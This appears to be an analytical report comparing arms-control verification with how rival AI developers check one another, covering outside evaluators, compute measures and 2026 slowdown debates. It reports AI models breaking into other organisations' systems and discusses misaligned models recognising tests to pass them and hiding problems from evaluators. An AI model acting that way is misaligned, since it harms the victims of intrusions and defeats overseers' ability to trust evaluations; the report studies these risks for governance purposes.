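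Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had much the same fear as the British between the wars. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that inspectors might have exposed the Soviet Union's exaggerated claims about its nuclear forces. His suspicion of the inspectors' motives also had some basis, since American officials hoped inspections would help open up Soviet society.

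Tests above ground and under water raised no such difficulty. Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, recalls that officials generally thought the available sensors were good enough to monitor them. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, but the Soviet Union refused. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, point out that this ban would have needed no inspections. In August 1962, the Americans and British put forward a draft treaty covering all tests except those underground. The Soviet Union accepted most of it the following July, after ten days of talks. These tests had already been easy enough to monitor in 1961, so better verification can't explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind.

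### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

In October 1962, the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, which frightened both sides. Their leaders wrote about arms control in the letters they exchanged at the end of the crisis. Goodby reports the general view that the crisis was the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a test ban.

But Khrushchev went on rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963. The breakthrough came only after secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. There were other pressures too. People around the world feared radioactive fallout, Macmillan kept pressing Kennedy for a treaty, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, which was about to become a nuclear power. Averell Harriman, who led the American negotiators, thought that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

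The Cuban missile crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement, and the August 1962 draft of a partial test ban gave them one they could accept quickly. The crisis did not make inspections more acceptable. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three a year, but in July 1963 he refused to allow any.

The treaty also required little restraint. It reduced fallout, but both superpowers continued to develop weapons by testing them underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of such tests. Kimball and Boese add that public pressure for a complete ban weakened once the most visible tests had stopped.

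The Joint Chiefs' position counts against Coe and Vaynman's argument that hawks oppose arms control mainly because the trade-off rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy them. In April 1963, the Chiefs argued that the United States had to test in every environment to achieve or maintain its superiority. Perfect inspections would not have answered that argument, because the Chiefs wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union stopped, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would.

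### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so each side needed inspectors on the ground. American negotiators first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time. They dropped this demand after realising that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to secret American factories.

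The two sides solved this by agreeing to less inspection. Each could station inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory made a banned missile and a permitted one, and their first stages were identical. American engineers devised a sensor to identify which missile was leaving the factory without revealing the permitted one's technical details.

Soviet politics had also changed. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the leadership decided that the armed forces opposed inspections mostly to hide their own waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a discovery that the trade-off was milder than it had seemed. But leaders who want a treaty may persuade themselves that their secrets are harmless, in which case the trade-off would have seemed milder partly because they wanted a treaty. Vaynman's later book argues that political upheaval at home,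 such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

Inspection did not make the treaty permanent. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes a similar setback in 2023, when Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

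### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. A laboratory that makes germ weapons can be small and look much like one that makes vaccines, so spies and satellites could not show whether a state was complying. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, such a deal should not have been possible. The United States could accept it without trusting the Soviet Union, since it had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them.

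The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Even after discovering the programme, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has a permanent body of inspectors who visit civilian chemical plants and the stockpiles that member states declare. By 2023, they had confirmed that every declared stockpile had been destroyed. Undeclared weapons are harder to find. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks.

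Inspections may not fully explain the better record on chemical weapons, because that treaty was a product of the end of the Cold War. In earlier talks, the Soviet Union wanted inspections to be voluntary, and in 1984 American officials were divided over whether to let foreign inspectors into all government sites.

### Which came first

| Treaty | What rivals could check | What they agreed | Which came first |
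|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Very little | A complete ban without inspectors | Political will, at least in the United States |
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests anywhere except underground | A ban on those tests only | The means of checking |
| INF, 1987 | Missiles leaving a factory, with inspectors on site | Elimination of a class of missiles | Political will, which then made inspection acceptable |
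| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Declared stockpiles and plants | A complete ban with inspectors | Political will, followed by inspectors |

SALT I, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range missiles, is the best evidence that verification can make rival states hold back weapons. A similar American proposal, which would have required inspections, had failed in 1964. Satellites then made it possible to count missile silos from space, and the United States stopped insisting on inspectors. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could not count the missiles themselves. But politics had changed too, because a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States.

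Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of verification matter. Katzke and Futerman also think that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to an agreement on superintelligence than technology is. The treaties mostly support them, but the 1963 test ban shows that it helps to work out early how compliance will be checked. When the political mood changed, the negotiators had a treaty ready that required no inspections.

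### Can inspectors recognise a superintelligence project?

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification. They draw on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which argues that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. But they argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres full of specialised chips, and because no economy can depend on a system that does not yet exist. Satellites could spot the data centres without revealing any secrets.

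This argument is weaker now that commercial and frontier systems share the same computing centres. Analysts can use satellite images to find a data centre and estimate its power use, but not to tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a more capable model. In this respect a data centre is more like an aircraft factory between the wars than a battleship. A company may also build its next model from the one it sells, so there may be no separate superintelligence project to find until late in its development.

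Inspectors who went inside could learn more, but they might also see customers' data, military work and the methods used to train the models. Those methods would be especially sensitive because an inspector who understood one could use it back home, whereas copying a missile after an inspection is much harder. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from computers that run military AI. That would protect military secrets but not commercial ones, and companies would have less freedom to move chips between training and serving customers. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with far fewer chips.

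States could instead limit what is easy to see, as they did with missile launchers. A cap on the total computing power in large data centres would not require anyone to know what each chip was doing, but it would restrict useful AI along with dangerous AI. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but at a huge cost to their economies. A cap could also push developers towards whatever it did not cover, such as more efficient training methods, much as the test ban pushed testing underground.

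A better approach may be to design inspections that check one thing and reveal little else, as the INF sensor did. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor, much like an evaluator embedded in an AI company. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report cheating and keep their other secrets, but a rival can abuse such an arrangement, as the CIA did when it infiltrated the inspections in Iraq. Whether today's AI evaluators could do this job depends on what access companies give them.

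Inspectors under these treaties counted missiles, watched factory gates and confirmed that stockpiles were gone. No treaty required anyone to prove that a weapon was safe, for example that a warhead would not explode by accident. The record of arms control is therefore evidence about verified restraint, and does not directly support the idea that verified safety would slow a race. Judging whether an AI system is safe would be harder than counting chips, and would probably require inspectors to see more of the developer's secrets.

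## What can rival AI developers check about one another today?

Rivals can test the models a developer has released, but they learn little about the ones it is still building. They rely on outside evaluators for information from inside the company, and those evaluators see only what the developer allows and publish only part of it. Nobody can yet prove to rivals that a model is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its developers intend.

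| What a rival wants to know | Who can check | How soon | What reaches the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a released model behaves | Anyone, including the rival | Within days | Everything the rival finds |
| Whether a large training run is under way | Satellite analysts can see the data centre, but only insiders can see the run | While the data centre is going up | A rough idea of the computing power, but not of its use |
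| How strong an unreleased model is | Evaluators whom the developer lets in | After weeks or months | Conclusions, often without the best evidence |
| Whether a model is aligned | Nobody, with confidence | No settled method exists | Test results, opinions and records of failures |

### Released models

Anyone who pays for access to a released model can test it, including the developer's competitors. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Rivals can run these models on their own computers and study them indefinitely without the developer's permission.

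In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results that August, OpenAI's under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025). Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that they would not block the tests, something no ordinary customer could have arranged. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but it saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

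Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so its verdict is more believable than OpenAI's own would have been. Such a verdict can also reduce a developer's fear that a rival's system is more dangerous than its own, so the developer needs less trust before it slows down.

But the exercise covered only models already on sale, and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results came out. To tell whether a rival is pulling ahead, a developer needs to know about the rival's unreleased models.

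### Training runs

A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so rivals can learn from satellite images in advance how much computing power a developer will have, but not how the developer will use it. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Rivals could not have confirmed this delay with satellite images.

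Companies rarely publish the information rivals would need to check on them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic instead shows such information to outside evaluators and leaves them to tell the public what it implies about risk.

Even an exact count of a rival's chips might not reveal that its progress had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. As Brinsa (2026) summarises in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team confidently ruled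 out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI's help accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up by October. A rival that watched only Anthropic's data centres would have had no reason to suspect the change.

### Unreleased models

Rivals first got an independent assessment of several companies' internal models in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. With a few exceptions that the report identifies, the companies withheld no information that mattered to METR's conclusions.

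In September, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which each leading company would host a team of embedded evaluators to check its training methods as well as its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same.

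Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to staff, but that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Six evaluators from METR followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says that they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

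Anthropic's power to redact greatly limited the evidence METR could publish in its assessment of the company's pace. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and researchers who could explain the numbers. It did not ask to try the models itself. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

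Two weeks earlier, METR had published a much more limited review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had far better access for the later assessment, but much of what persuaded it stayed secret. Coe and Vaynman found a similar trade-off in arms control, where a check thorough enough to convince a rival may also reveal something valuable to the rival. Here the secrets could help a competitor go faster, so there is a legitimate reason to withhold them, even if secrecy is also convenient.

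Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement more than was ideal.

### What the evaluators added

Rivals still learned something from METR that Anthropic had not told them. In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public version would have informed readers better if it had given the speed-up as roughly two.

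METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This public disagreement shows that METR was doing more than repeating what Anthropic told it.

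However, the review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it could have made as much progress in that time as it once made in thirty-two weeks. A rival that waited for an independent verdict before responding would have given Anthropic that head start.

The estimate was also imprecise. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combination of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about as well. The benchmarks may also be a poor guide to open-ended research, where choosing the next experiment is often harder than carrying it out.

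### Whose inspector?

A rival that cannot test the evidence itself has to trust the inspector who did, and Anthropic's evaluators are not yet fully independent. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but says neither source exists yet.

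Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticises METR more harshly. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also houses some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

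These objections are fair, but METR voluntarily disclosed its social ties, and its disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence of independence. A competitor may also care less about METR's friendships than about whether everyone faces the same inspection. METR's spring pilot came closer to this, because four rivals opened their internal models to one evaluator during the same weeks. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued for repeatable tests. These would also help, because a rival that can run a test on its own models at least knows what the result means.

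The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, spread the idea of outside audits to more companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

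| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
| Internal team | Confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assesses whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes any problems |

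The auditor's report therefore goes to the company's directors, and a competitor would see it only if the company chose to share it. The auditor also checks whether the controls work, not how fast the company develops AI, so a company could pass without slowing down. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and they could eventually use those meetings to decide what auditors should tell competitors. Each company currently decides this for itself.

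### A common yardstick

Developers would find it easier to agree on a limit if they measured capability the same way. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which InfoQ summarises. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and its log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next.

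Pachocki put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Later models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 helped OpenAI's researchers solve several open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right continuation rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. Companies would agree on a log-perplexity that none of their models would go below until monitoring and safety had reached specified milestones.

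How well a model predicts text is an attractive shared measure because it gives one number, it changes smoothly as models improve, and an evaluator could report it without explaining how the developer achieved it. But different models divide text into pieces of different lengths, so the companies would have to use the same text and adjust for the difference. They would also have to keep the text secret, since a model that has seen it in training will predict it unusually well.

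A developer near the limit would have a different reason to cheat, because it would want its model to look weak. The simplest way would be to submit an older version and hide its best one, so the measure would work only if somebody inside the company knew which models existed. The measure also mostly captures progress in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning afterwards can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions, and the acceleration METR found for Anthropic was in performance on tasks. A company could therefore stay above the agreed perplexity and still get ahead.

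### Why alignment is hardest to show

A model's capabilities are easier to check than its intentions, because solving a hard problem shows that the model can solve it, while good behaviour is much weaker evidence of good intentions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that plans to "verify" and "audit" safety depend on a science that barely exists. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model trustworthy or merely taught it to do well on the tests.

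Models can also recognise a test. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety document that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, reports that the model sometimes told its testers it thought it was being tested.

A misaligned model that can recognise tests could make even a test as informative as the inspection in the earlier example, where a pass raised a rival's estimate from 50 to 91 percent, nearly uninformative. Suppose an aligned model always passes, while a misaligned model passes one time in ten when it doesn't recognise the test. If the misaligned model recognises the test nine times in ten and always passes when it does, it passes 91 percent of the time overall. A pass then raises the rival's estimate that the model is aligned only from 50 to 52 percent.

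This is a worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure, and may not behave any differently as a result. But a sceptical rival has no reason to assume the best, and the developer cannot easily prove that its model would have behaved the same way if it had suspected nothing. A failed test would still show that the model is misaligned, since in this example only misaligned models fail.

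Evaluators can also study records of a model's ordinary work, but there are usually far too many for people to read. METR's investigators used AI models to analyse the records of the Hugging Face incident. A model that did this kind of analysis badly without showing it could hide a problem from evaluators.

### Checks between states

Every company in METR's spring pilot and every signatory of the Accord is American. A Chinese developer can read what METR publishes, but it has little reason to trust an organisation working inside Anthropic's offices to inspect American companies on its behalf. American companies can study Chinese models after release, but they know much less about what is happening inside the companies that made them.

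*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several agreements that states might make about AI and how they could check one another's compliance. It treats verification as partly an engineering problem, because inspectors would need to confirm how a data centre is using its chips without seeing the work itself. Tools secure enough for rival governments to rely on take time to develop and test, so a government that wants a deal in two years would need to start building them now.

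A deal to slow down at a critical moment would probably be harder to enforce than the easiest arms treaties, but some versions avoid the hardest checks. For example, each side could destroy a large share of its AI chips. Inspectors could watch, as they did when missiles and chemical weapons were destroyed, without learning anything about either side's models. Both countries would then develop AI more slowly even if they didn't trust each other's intentions.

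The inspectors would still have to know how many chips each side had at the start, and a government could hide some, as Syria apparently did with its chemical weapons. A country could also steal a rival's finished model and catch up without any training run for inspectors to find, and AI companies are not yet secure enough to rule this out.

For now, the United States and China have agreed on a much more modest measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set it up. A phone call proves nothing by itself, but if one side warned of a specific failure, the other would know what to look for in its own systems.

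### The evidence closest to hand

Today, rivals can most easily get evidence that a model has already done something dangerous. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, but a model that breaks into another company's network has done so even if it thought it was being tested, and the victim usually has its own records. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident appeared about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part, less than a third of the time METR took to publish its view of Anthropic's July models. Rivals also have little reason to doubt a company that reports its own failures. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. But rivals still depend on companies to look for such failures and admit them.

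Verified safety is the furthest from being possible today, because it requires a science of alignment as well as access. Verified restraint is in between, and whether it can be checked depends on what a developer promises. Suppose Anthropic had promised to cut its pace by 30 percent, from twice the old rate to 1.4 times that rate. METR could not have told whether Anthropic had kept the promise, because even without a cut, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3.

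A promise about a particular event is much easier to check. InfoQ reports that Anthropic is trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training ends before using a new frontier model for AI capabilities research. An evaluator with an employee's access could find out when training finished and what staff did with the model over the next two weeks. METR has already seen when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. It could tell competitors whether the company had waited, without revealing how strong the model was or how Anthropic had built it.

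## What happened when developers tried to slow down in 2026?

In 2026, AI developers slowed down for a few weeks at a time, mostly after their own models had done something alarming. By mid-September, the leaders of four of the biggest American developers had agreed publicly that progress should be slower, but rivals could check little of what any of them did about it. The year therefore gives a rough idea of how much developers slow down when they share that intention but can't verify each other's actions. The evidence is limited because an election, a record stock market flotation and several security failures happened in the same few months, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved if their leaders had said nothing.

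### From doubt to agreement

In January, Amodei doubted that anyone could persuade other developers to stop. On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside his company, said the world should have the option to pause AI development. Axios describes this as the first explicit call by a leading developer for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The call did not itself start a pause, and work continued.

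The July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", spread the idea across the industry. Amodei signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed. Critics said that the signatories wanted regulations that would suit their employers, were showing off their virtue, and were naive about China. They also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves. The signatories said that competition prevented this, but that explanation is hard to test until a company tries to slow down alone.

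The pressure grew in September. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did, while its chief scientist hoped for a slowdown. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI building better versions of itself. An Anthropic researcher also resigned, warning of the danger to humanity.

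Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Berkowitz records what followed. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had pointedly stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and OpenAI made it known the same day that it would not go public in 2026. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

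Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. By 2026, he believed that researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

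His plan ended with international agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still.

The governments did much less than this. The White House Accord of 29 September was a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled. The United States and China also set up their incident hotline that month. When Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke,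 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

### What the companies did

AI companies disclosed at least four interruptions to their training in 2026. Three appear in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack and its aftermath and in Anthropic's announcement at the end of November. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fourth, at Anthropic in the summer.

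| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and a new model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training of its most capable models | Until October | A research model got limited access to the internet |
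| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In the first three cases, a company stopped because it was alarmed by its own systems, and it didn't need to trust anyone else to do so. Only the last case looks like a response to the general danger everyone had been discussing.

Developers kept releasing products. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI presented several that it had designed to work more independently, including a personal assistant. Google DeepMind, whose co-founder had endorsed Amodei's essay, released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba also launched flagship models in October and November.

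Releases are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI, though. A model released in November may have finished its main training before Amodei wrote his essay, and one long training run can produce several products. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence because it covered unreleased models. It found that progress in October, a month after the essay, was about twice as fast as before.

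The interruptions were short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, and they did little to offset that speed. Six weeks is between 6 and 12 percent of the time he wanted. Even if a company stopped all its work for six weeks in a year, a doubled pace would fall only to about 1.8 times the old one, and these companies stopped only part of their work. The summer pauses may still have been worthwhile, since OpenAI used its pause to improve monitoring, but they didn't change the overall direction of the year.

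### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals on November 30. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and tie advances in capability to safety. Under the last rule, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

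He also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to alignment and related projects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

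The other new measure was the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei conceded that this was much shorter than the 60 days or more he had discussed earlier in the essay. He thought it would still prevent each model from immediately starting to improve the next, and give researchers more time to study a model first.

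The wait delays Anthropic's work only slightly, because its staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait would set them back by a little over two days, and a 60-day wait by ten.

OpenAI's proposal came a few hours later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that they wanted developers to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*,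 found it comical that the head of one of the biggest AI developers worried about the pace as if someone else controlled it.

Reece thinks Amodei cares more about how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman about how far it gets ahead of people. Developers could race until they reached a ceiling, whereas a speed limit would constrain them immediately. But both proposals would let capability rise only as safety improves, which Fudenberg and Koh call moving along the safety threshold. The companies had no agreed way to find that threshold. OpenAI wanted others to join it in publishing each model's perplexity, while Anthropic wanted OpenAI to adopt its practice of using embedded evaluators.

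### Should a careful developer stop first?

During the autumn, people who worry about AI debated whether a careful company should stop even if its rivals carried on. The writer Scott Alexander thought it should not, and in *Against SURA* he criticized a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which safety-minded companies must stop, their worried employees must quit, and worried countries must restrict AI, whatever anyone else does. Alexander objected that this position has no plan for what happens if the race continues.

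Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but expects it to fail. He therefore places much of his hope in Plan C, in which the companies that take safety most seriously stay ahead and use their lead to make the most dangerous systems safe before less careful rivals catch up. They can't do this if they have stopped, or if the employees who care most about safety have left. So he thinks a unilateral stop would give up Plan C, the more likely route to safety, for at most a slightly better chance of a global pause.

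Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the economic case for the same view. Monitoring and delay are expensive, and only a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Decker's post is sponsored by Mechanize, an AI company, though he promises that his views are independent.)

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave illustrative figures for the risk of stopping alone. If a hurried race has an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and only 60 percent with another developer in the lead, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by stopping alone.

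The source of such figures is a problem. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as a nationalist's open call for America to dominate AI, since both reason that AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we must get there first. Any developer can reason this way about itself, which is how Tan's "saviour premium" keeps a race going. The 60 percent isn't fixed either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company at the front induces others to race, so part of the danger Anthropic hopes to forestall may be a response to Anthropic itself.

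Alexander's position is less stark in his reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). His first choice is still a pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail.

Somebody would have to make the first offer, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had described on 3 November how a company might do so. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. It defines the pause in whatever way suits its teams, moves people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow.

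This answers much of Alexander's objection, because a company that resumes with its staff intact has lost only time. In the first worked example, if the harm is 5 and both developers race, each expects 0. A developer that stops for good gets 5 if its rival follows and −2 if not, so stopping is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 29 percent likely to follow. Now suppose the race would last two years, with payoffs building up evenly, and the developer stops for three months to see whether its rival follows. Stopping is then worthwhile even if the rival is only about 6 percent likely to follow. The estimate is less reassuring near the end of a race, when three months might decide the winner.

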